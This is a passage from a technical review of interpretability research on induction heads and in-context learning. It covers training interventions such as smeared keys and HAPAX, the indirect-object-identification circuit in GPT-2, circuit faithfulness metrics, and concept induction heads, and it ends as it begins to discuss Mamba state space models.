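Part of the 2022 hypothesis is that language models become able to learn in context because induction heads form. Ablating the heads in a finished model can't test this, because the model might have learned the same tasks another way if those heads had never formed, or might have needed them only earlier in training. Several groups have therefore changed training so that the heads form sooner, later or hardly at all.

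A finished model also may not show the order in which its parts developed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a task in which the model must avoid naming a person the text has already mentioned twice. Finished models have heads that promote the candidate names and heads that suppress the repeated one. During training, the model learned to promote the repeated name while suppression was still weak, and its performance fell below chance.

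### Smeared keys

The keys in a one-layer model carry no record of the previous token, which induction needs. Olsson and colleagues supplied that record with a "smeared key" architecture, in which each head mixes every key with the previous one:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trainable number, one per head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a weight between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key. The values stay unmixed, so a head can find a position by the token before it and still copy the token at that position.

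For example, a start token might be followed by A B C D A, with a full match between the final A and a key scoring 5. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.1, nine tenths of the key at B comes from A, so B scores 4.5. Each A scores 0.5 from its own key, and B gets about 93% of the attention. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.5, B and both As each score 2.5 and get about 31% of the attention. For a head to become an induction head, training therefore has to lower $\alpha$.

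Olsson and colleagues predicted that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, smeared keys should make the phase change occur in one-layer models and might make it come earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads are just one of several major mechanisms, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first possibility. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than usual.

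This is better evidence than the training curves because the researchers intervened and the token-loss difference changed in response. They still rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, and they present smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, meaning a model with this mechanism and little else can achieve the gain. A larger model could achieve the gain in several ways at once, or start with induction heads and later replace them.

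Smeared keys also let a head attend to any given pair of neighbouring tokens, such as "New" followed by "York", whether or not either token matches the current one. Some of the one-layer models' gain could come from this rather than from induction.

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a design in which each attention head mixes a token's key and value with those of the previous token, using four trainable numbers. These numbers start at random, so some heads are already close to induction heads when training begins. On random sequences from an 8,000-token vocabulary, one layer of this kind learned induction perfectly and much faster than two ordinary layers. Using four ordinary layers instead of two didn't speed up learning.

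The researchers then trained models to memorise about 200 fixed three-token sequences. Mixing didn't affect how well the models learned these, so it doesn't make all learning easier. The design also improved language models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters, but those experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from induction.

### Making copying unprofitable

Helping induction heads form can show that they are enough for some gain, but testing whether a model needs them requires hindering them, which has proved hard. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) first added a term to the loss that penalized prefix-matching attention, but the models learned to attend one position further along and copy from there. They also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then developed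 about three times as many induction heads as usual.

Both attempts left copying as useful to the model as before. Changing the data works better. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data of a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to repeated patterns made induction heads form earlier and become stronger, while suppressing those patterns prevented the circuit from forming.

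Şahin and colleagues' final method, HAPAX, applies the same idea to a model with a billion parameters. (The name comes from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.) The model reads ordinary text, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if it completes a pair that has already appeared in the same context. In symbols, the excluded positions are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1},x_i) = (x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } 1<i<j\,\}$$

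In the text A B C D A B, the rule excludes only the last B. The second A still counts because the pair D A is new. The rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%), each of which completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context.

Under this rule, whenever the current token has appeared before and the next token still counts toward the loss, the next token differs from every token that followed the current one earlier. Literal induction is therefore always wrong at the positions that count. This matters for interpreting the results, because HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes copying where it fails.

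The method suppressed copying. At the end of training, accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than in a normally trained model. To test whether the choice of excluded tokens mattered, and not just their number, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens in each context. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on random sequences was 93.7% for the normal model, 93.5% for the random-exclusion model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The gap between HAPAX and normal training was larger at step 5,000 than at the end, so some copying seems to have developed later despite the rule.

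### Few-shot tasks without copying

The researchers tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers normally have to come from outside the prompt, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense. Each prompt had five examples. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can still turn up among the examples. In a second version of the test, the researchers used only examples with a different answer from the one the model had to give. Average accuracy was as follows:

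| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letter rules (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
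| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model did about as well as the normal one on the standard test and better on the second. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples in the prompt than with one, so they were using the examples and not just recalling facts.

I think the second comparison overstates the HAPAX model's ability. Its training taught it to avoid repeating what it had just seen, and the answer in this test never appears in the examples. Sentiment classification shows the problem most clearly. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", all five examples have the label that is wrong for the test question, and a model can score well by choosing the other one. In a larger HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters, sentiment accuracy rose from 28.8% to 86.7% when the researchers kept the answer out of the examples. I don't see why less relevant examples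 would teach the task better.

The same tendency lowers HAPAX's score in the standard test. When the task was to name a musician's instrument, with only four possible answers, HAPAX scored 1.4% and the normal model scored 23.9%. The three whole-sentence tasks also lower HAPAX's average a lot. Without them, the standard averages are about 18.8% for normal training and 20.4% for HAPAX.

The grammar and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because keeping the answer out barely changed either model's accuracy. HAPAX was more accurate on both, but part of its lead may come from making fewer copying errors, so I wouldn't conclude that suppressing induction improves few-shot learning. The results are still good evidence that a model can learn to do such tasks with far less literal copying than usual.

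HAPAX did much worse than the normal model on tasks where the answer is in the question. When asked to repeat the first of three listed words, the normal model scored 94.9% and HAPAX scored 19.1%. This result is expected if induction heads matter much more for finding and copying an answer than for producing a new one.

The timing also supports this. In two extra pairs of training runs, accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose in the normal and HAPAX models together. The normal models' token-loss difference had already jumped by step 1,600. If accuracy could rise only after that jump, the HAPAX models, which never had it, should have fallen behind.

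### Token-loss difference on tokens that can't be copied

HAPAX greatly reduced the token-loss difference. In the extra runs, it peaked at 0.45 nats in the normal models and settled at 0.42. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so the models were worse at predicting the 500th token than the 50th. By this 2022 measure, they had no in-context learning, even though they soon learned the few-shot tasks.

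Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from HAPAX's. HAPAX had the lower loss at both positions, which isn't surprising, because it was trained on this kind of token.

The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mostly from literal copying. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that the token-loss difference in finished models depends more on induction heads than few-shot accuracy does. However, tokens that copying can't predict are probably harder on average at position 500 than at position 50, so the recalculated difference may understate how much context helps.

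### What HAPAX leaves in place

HAPAX weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps. Many of the remaining heads attended to the right token without copying it. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the normal model.

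Some of this attention may arise without any reward for copying. Models have other uses for previous-token heads, such as joining the pieces of a word. Şahin and colleagues patched the output of an early layer with such heads from a partly trained model into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is still very low, but the heads that responded most were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. Their random starting weights apparently gave them a slight tendency to match prefixes.

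The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that few-shot learning needs a small amount of induction. The rule also covers only exact pairs, so a HAPAX model can still gain from the looser matching in the 2022 hypothesis. The HAPAX model developed function-vector heads, which remained important for the few-shot tasks. It also developed concept heads, which copy whole words as units, about as strongly as the normal model did.

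Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter rule that also excluded pairs of similar tokens, defined as those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.3. Copying of random sequences fell by 89%, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. This could mean that looser matching matters for few-shot learning, or that the model learned less because the rule excluded 52.5% of the training tokens, including many that copying wouldn't have predicted. Excluding 52.5% of tokens at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the random-exclusion control matched only the milder rule. Translation improved even under the strict rule, from 4.3% to 7.9%, so the loss of training signal did not hurt every skill.

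The main results come from one random seed. Two extra pairs of runs showed the same patterns, though they used different hardware and a different number format. So did the comparison at 2.8 billion parameters, where the results were 23.0% for normal training and 25.2% for HAPAX in the standard test, and 18.4% and 30.3% with the answer kept out. These models are small by current standards, and neither the normal nor the HAPAX models translate well, so abilities that appear only in larger models could still depend on induction heads. The random-exclusion control also stopped after 5,000 of the 19,900 steps.

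### Extra practice at copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training a model to copy might improve its few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They inserted snippets between the natural training texts. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. For other models, they reversed the second set of tokens or used a mixture of both kinds of snippet. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size were trained for the same number of updates, and the results were averaged over three seeds.

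Training on the snippets didn't help much. On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, scores were nearly the same with and without them. On 19 simpler tasks, many of which involve picking or changing a word, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text clearly did best. Models trained only on natural text also predicted ordinary text better at every size. At a billion parameters, their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 14.1, compared with 14.9 for models trained with any of the three kinds of snippet.

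The snippets also did not always produce more induction. At the two smaller model sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network when training included snippets. But at the largest size, the natural-only model had its first strong heads in earlier layers than the others. It also had 12 selected heads with positive copying scores, compared with 6 in the best model trained with snippets. The reversed snippets did not produce heads that copy backwards at any size.

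Sabry and Belz then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer and measured the change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks, as a percentage of each model's own score. For the billion-parameter models, the results were:

| Training text | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With repeated snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |
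| With reversed snippets | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both kinds | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The researchers conclude that models depend more on induction heads learned from natural text than on those learned from snippets, which are more redundant. A head can have a high induction score even if the model doesn't depend on it much. They suggest that early practice leads several heads to learn induction, and that these heads later serve as backups for one another.

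The general point is sound, but the ranking is less certain. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads, the natural-only model's drop is 15.5 points and the reversed-snippet model's is 13.6. For the half-billion-parameter models, the same subtraction gives 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 for repeated snippets, which reverses the order. Snippets also replaced some natural text, which may explain part of the lost performance. The study shows that more practice at literal copying isn't a reliable way to improve few-shot learning. Aoyama and colleagues, who didn't add snippets, similarly found no simple relationship between when induction heads emerged and a model's final loss, and the models whose heads formed earliest were not consistently the best.

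### Models that grow or loop

The October 2026 study *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares an ordinary 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model with two alternatives. One starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle four until it has 36, after which the copies train separately. The other runs the same block of eight layers twice in each pass, so it has 28 distinct layers but the same effective depth. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

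The grown and looped models both gained more from context than the ordinary model, as measured by token-loss difference, although this was partly because they were worse at predicting early tokens. The grown model's predictions became as good as the ordinary model's at around token 1,000 and were better after that, while the looped model's remained worse throughout. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary model when the prompt had eight examples.

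Growth also multiplied the induction heads. The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the twelve came from two of those four, which were already strong before the first duplication. When the researchers removed many induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference both fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

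This doesn't show that the extra induction heads caused the better few-shot learning. Growth and looping also change much else about a network, and the researchers trained only one language model of each kind at each size. In a separate task with handwritten characters, a plain four-layer model also learned from context sooner than a 12-layer one. The grown model behaved much like the four-layer model it came from, so starting with few layers may matter more than duplicating any particular head.

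The study also gives another reason to distrust the token-loss difference as a measure of progress. The difference declined over training in all three models while their few-shot accuracy rose, because predictions of early tokens improved more than those of later ones.

### Needing induction and relying on it

HAPAX tests whether few-shot ability can develop when copying is weak, while the growth study tests how much a finished model relies on heads it already has. The two results are compatible, since a model can rely heavily on induction heads because its training made them plentiful, even if it would have developed another method without them. Only HAPAX provides direct evidence about the claim about development.

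The growth and snippet studies are harder to reconcile, because both report extra or redundant induction heads but reach opposite conclusions about how much the model relies on them. Their different methods of removing heads may explain this. Sabry and Belz removed one head per layer, which leaves any backups in the same layer intact. The growth study removed up to 20% of all heads in order of their scores, which would remove many of the copies together, and the greater reliance appeared at larger shares. The heads were also trained differently. Snippets train copying on random tokens, whereas the grown model's heads learned on natural text and kept training on it after duplication, so later layers had more opportunity to build on their output.

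I think the evidence now weighs against the view that few-shot learning can't emerge until literal induction heads abruptly form. The evidence against the looser hypothesis about matching similar items is much weaker, since the only experiment that suppressed such matching also discarded more than half of the training signal. A useful next step would be to train a grown model under the HAPAX rule, which would show whether its few-shot advantage persists when training does little to reward copying by its early heads.

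## Circuits traced head by head in pretrained Transformers

Scores and ablations show which heads matter for a task on average, but not what each head contributes to a particular prediction. Some researchers have therefore picked one behaviour of a pretrained model and traced it back through the heads that produce it. This work is also relevant to the looser hypothesis that heads match similar items as well as identical ones.

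### Three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model

Olsson and colleagues started with three heads: one that copies text literally, one that helps with translation, and one that matches lines of the same category. When a sentence has already appeared in another language, the translation head attends to the earlier version roughly word by word, jumping around where the word order differs. At "January bird", the pattern-matching head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same structure, and less to "grey bird", which shares a word.

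Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why a head that copies random tokens might also do this. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as translating English into English is copying. Alternatively, the head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent may have similar vectors. They could not reverse-engineer the heads to test either explanation.

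Hand-picked examples like these show only that the hypothesis is plausible. The researchers mention seeing many heads that translate among the model's 1,600, but they didn't count them or test whether removing any made the model's translations worse.

### Mary, John and 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a complete behaviour in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small assigns the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit is 3.56 higher on average, which makes it about 35 times as likely.

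The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (2 heads) | "went" | first "John" | Records that John came just before |
| Duplicate-token (3) | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that John is a repeat, and where he first appeared |
| Induction (4) | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
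| S-inhibition (4) | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from John |
| Name-mover (3) | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover (2) | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover (8) | final "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers are removed |

(The S stands for "subject", here John.)

In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Literal induction would instead predict "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first, and the two main induction heads do copy in this way on repeated random tokens. A head can therefore pass both tests for an induction head and still help with a task in which the model doesn't continue a repeated sequence. When removing induction heads hurts performance on a task, as it did in some of the experiments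 on larger models, that alone doesn't show that the model was copying.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated them by taking these heads' output from altered sentences. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Let $t$ be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is a random name and −1 if it is the other name. The logit difference was then roughly

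$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

so the position matters more than twice as much as the name. With the right name but the wrong position, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99. The model then prefers "John".

The purpose of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's prediction less confident, which would reduce the loss when the name movers are wrong.

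### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it. It can't tell whether the head affects the logits directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate a single connection. To find out whether a head affects the name movers' queries, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both.
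2. They ran the original sentence again, holding every head at its original output except the one under test. That head got its output from the three-name version. They saved the queries that the name movers would have computed from this.
3. They ran the original sentence once more with those queries in place, let the later layers respond normally, and measured the logit difference.

Step 2 freezes the other heads, so the tested head can affect the queries only through the residual stream and the MLPs. A large drop in the logit difference means the connection matters.

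The researchers worked backwards from the logits. By patching the heads' direct paths to the output, they found three heads that push the output towards the correct name, which they called name movers, and two that push it away. Patching the name movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads, and patching the S-inhibition heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads. The induction heads' keys depended on two previous-token heads.

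This last step confirms K-composition in a pretrained model with MLPs, where the original composition score had worked poorly. Wang and colleagues also looked for the pointer-arithmetic mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, in which an earlier head feeds the induction head's queries, but found no significant effect. Other induction heads in the model may work that way, since the test covered only the ones that matter for these sentences.

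### Testing the circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposes three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone, with every head outside it replaced by its average over three-name sentences. (The averages keep the grammar of each template but remove the information about which name repeats.)

**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs like the model. The difference $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's 3.56.

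**Completeness** asks whether the two still agree after losing the same heads. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, shows why the second test is necessary. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. But when the researchers removed the three name movers from the whole model, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because the backup heads took over. The simpler circuit has no backup heads, so it can't reproduce this.

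The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but it failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. The gap then reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets that caused it mixed heads from several groups with no obvious pattern.

**Minimality** means that every component of the circuit is needed. To test this, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove before each component. Removing the component as well then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, although for some components the change was little more than 1%.

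Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict which inputs would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, then repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning John again instead lowered it to 0.4%. The prediction was good, although they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

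The explanation covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, and the researchers didn't investigate why.

### Copying tokens and copying words

In the name task, each name is a single token. Translation is harder to explain with token-by-token induction, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that models also have concept induction heads, which copy a word or name as a unit.

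They looked for these heads in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeats the random tokens and ends with "w". In a corrupted prompt, different tokens replace the whole first half, so "waxwing" never appears in full. They took one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", patched it into the corrupted prompt, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose after the "w". A head that carries only the next token would carry "w", so a head that also raises "ax" is probably carrying the whole word.

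Token induction heads were identified by running the same test with random tokens in place of the word and measuring the probability of the next token. The concept and token rankings had few top heads in common, and the two scores were not correlated. Some heads also raised the probability of the second of two random tokens, but the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real names. The concept heads are therefore not just copying a fixed number of tokens ahead.

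Attention patterns fit this account. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", the word's last token. Earlier research suggests that models collect a word's meaning there. Some heads do both, but the separation is clearest for the highest-ranked heads.

Feucht and colleagues then removed heads while the model completed a list. Each prompt gave ten words and then the start of a parallel list, such as their translations. In Llama 2 7B the results were:

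| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Large drop | Little effect |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either kind of head can copy them. The other two Llama and OLMo models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, so part of the contrast comes from word length.

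Models were asked to copy whole passages after 32 token heads were removed. Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence, keeping its meaning but changing the word order and dropping a phrase. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

To test what the concept heads carry, the researchers ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched the output of its top 80 concept heads into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function-vector heads instead, the output language changed but the word's meaning stayed the same, so concept heads seem to carry the meaning of the word being translated, while function-vector heads seem to carry the task.

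These experiments support the looser hypothesis better than the 2022 examples do, because they show what the model loses without the heads. But the heads that matter for translation are mostly not those that score highest at copying random tokens, so the original definition of an induction head is a poor guide to where looser copying happens. This also helps explain why the HAPAX models developed concept heads about as strongly as normal models did, even though their training discouraged literal copying.

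Concept heads are less distinct from function-vector heads than the translation experiment suggests. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. Some concept heads in OLMo started out as token heads during training, much like the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt followed in Pythia. This pattern was less clear for the concept heads in Pythia.

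### Fifteen templates

Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, each with one repeated name and one that appears once, so their circuit may not explain how the model handles names elsewhere. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the circuit fails systematically on some harmless inputs, and that Franco and colleagues (2026) found that different templates produce different circuits. The same name mover can carry different internal signals for different templates. The original explanation also doesn't cover what happens in the sentences with an extra "Mary", where the S-inhibition heads attend to her second mention as well.

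Some evidence suggests that the circuit is useful beyond its templates. Merullo and colleagues (2024), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the name task and for a task about the colours of objects shared about 78% of their heads. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the name task through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the individual heads changed. Both studies compared whole heads, so they could have missed differences in how those heads connect.

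### What the 87% depends on

The faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with several reasonable methods. Replacing activations with those from one three-name sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over many such sentences. Removing individual connections gave higher scores than removing whole heads. The closest match to what Wang and colleagues proposed was removing every connection outside the circuit at the relevant token positions. This gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

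The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 6/7, or 86%. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gives 67% and 200%, which average to 133%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model disagree in many cases.

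Miller and colleagues argue that each kind of ablation tests something different, not that circuits are meaningless. Setting activations to zero removes all the information they carry, including the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test has to include the mechanism that supplies it. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

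They demonstrate this with a tiny Transformer whose algorithm they know, because a program compiled it directly into the weights. One of its connections carries only information about token positions. This connection counts as necessary if the researchers replace its signal with zeros, but not if they replace it with the signal from another text, because the positions are the same in both texts. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

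### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes these tests may also not be the only one that does. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve the name task with all other connections set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found two that chose the correct name every time. These had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. After 20 searches, just 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

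Chen and colleagues argue that this goes beyond backup heads, which take over after damage, because the alternative circuits are all present in the intact model. They think the search for circuits is still valid, since each circuit is a real and causally relevant way of doing the task, but that researchers should stop describing any one circuit as *the* mechanism.

Their smallest circuit chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time, but it may do so by a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on, which is a reason for caution about the criterion itself. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of one late head, and from that head to the output. The head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. Nothing feeds its queries or keys in this circuit, so it should attend about equally to every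 token. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name instead.

The number of different circuits also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to give the right answer, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

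Bayat Makou and colleagues studied literal copying, which is closer to the original induction task. Each text contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model must predict the target word next. They used ACDC, an automatic method that removes a connection if replacing its signal barely changes the model's predictions. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words that varied in how often they appear in the training data.

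The circuits for rare words were larger and looked specialised, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between frequency bands made no reliable difference. The researchers conclude that the circuits differ in structure but perform the same computation. As a check, they trained small models to copy after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and their tests detected two mechanisms in these models.

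The two studies seem to disagree about whether different circuits share a core, but they used different search methods. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits with little overlap and set everything else to zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept signals from similar texts and required each circuit to match the model's full prediction. The second study is better evidence about what a model normally does when it copies, and the first shows how many other subnetworks can produce the same answer. Neither study gives much support for treating the connections found in a single search as a complete explanation.

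Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut in evaluation inflates a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut is to keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even if the circuit includes only one of them. The extra connections can produce much of the measured accuracy.

### Explaining where heads attend

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs froze attention patterns, and the name circuit shows why this was a serious problem. For the sentence about Mary and John, such a graph could show that information flowed from "Mary" to the answer. It would leave out most of the reasoning, because the duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend.

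Kamath and colleagues' solution was to split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ is its strength at position $i$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_b$$

In our sentence, we might expect a large negative term that pairs a feature at the final "to", marking John as the repeated name, with a feature at the first "John". Researchers can then trace the two features back to the heads that produced them, much as Wang and colleagues did with path patching. The graph is much larger, though, because with 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms for each head.

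### Heads that depend on context

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measure how much of a model's attention depends on context, which tracing circuits one task at a time doesn't show. They compare each head with its own average behaviour. For every pair of vocabulary entries, they calculate the head's average attention from one to the other across a large body of text. Combining these weights with the average value vectors gives the head's mean field, a prediction of what the head will write based only on which tokens are involved.

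A head that links "keep" and "in" whenever they occur together is fairly easy to predict this way. An induction head is harder to predict because at "Mrs" it might attend to "Dursley" in one text and "Dalloway" in another, and an average over many texts describes neither. A head's actual output can differ from the prediction either because the head attends to different tokens than usual or because the vectors it reads contain information that earlier layers added from this particular text.

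Adler and colleagues replaced every attention head with its mean field in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, this did not change the loss on real text. The original and mean-field models began to diverge around the time induction heads appear, and the gap then widened. This agrees with the 2022 account of an early change from general statistics to the use of context. But neither this result nor the original training curves show that induction heads caused the change.

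In trained models, heads already known for in-context learning clustered near the top of a ranking by this gap. Heads that track position also ranked high, so a high rank doesn't identify a head's function. The measure may be most useful for deciding which heads to study. Adler and colleagues used it to select function-vector heads, and the resulting vectors transferred tasks to new prompts about as well as those from the usual patching method. The selection took a single forward pass, whereas patching has to test the heads one by one.

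## Whether state space models perform induction

A Transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new query with all the keys, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size state from one token to the next. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain an induction head in the 2021 sense. It could still run the same algorithm, which first records what came before each token and later uses that record to decide what to copy. Even if Mamba does this, methods designed for attention heads might not detect it.

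### A state instead of a list of tokens

At each position, one channel of a Mamba layer receives a number $x_t$ and updates its state $h_t$, a list of $N$ numbers:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

(In this literature, $h$ and $A$ stand for the state and its decay, not for a head and its attention pattern.) $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ sets how the layer writes the new input into the state, and $C_t$ sets how it reads the state out. In earlier state space models, these three were the same at every position. Mamba is a selective state space model, meaning that it computes them from the current input. If $\hat x_t$ is the vector of all channels at position $t$, then

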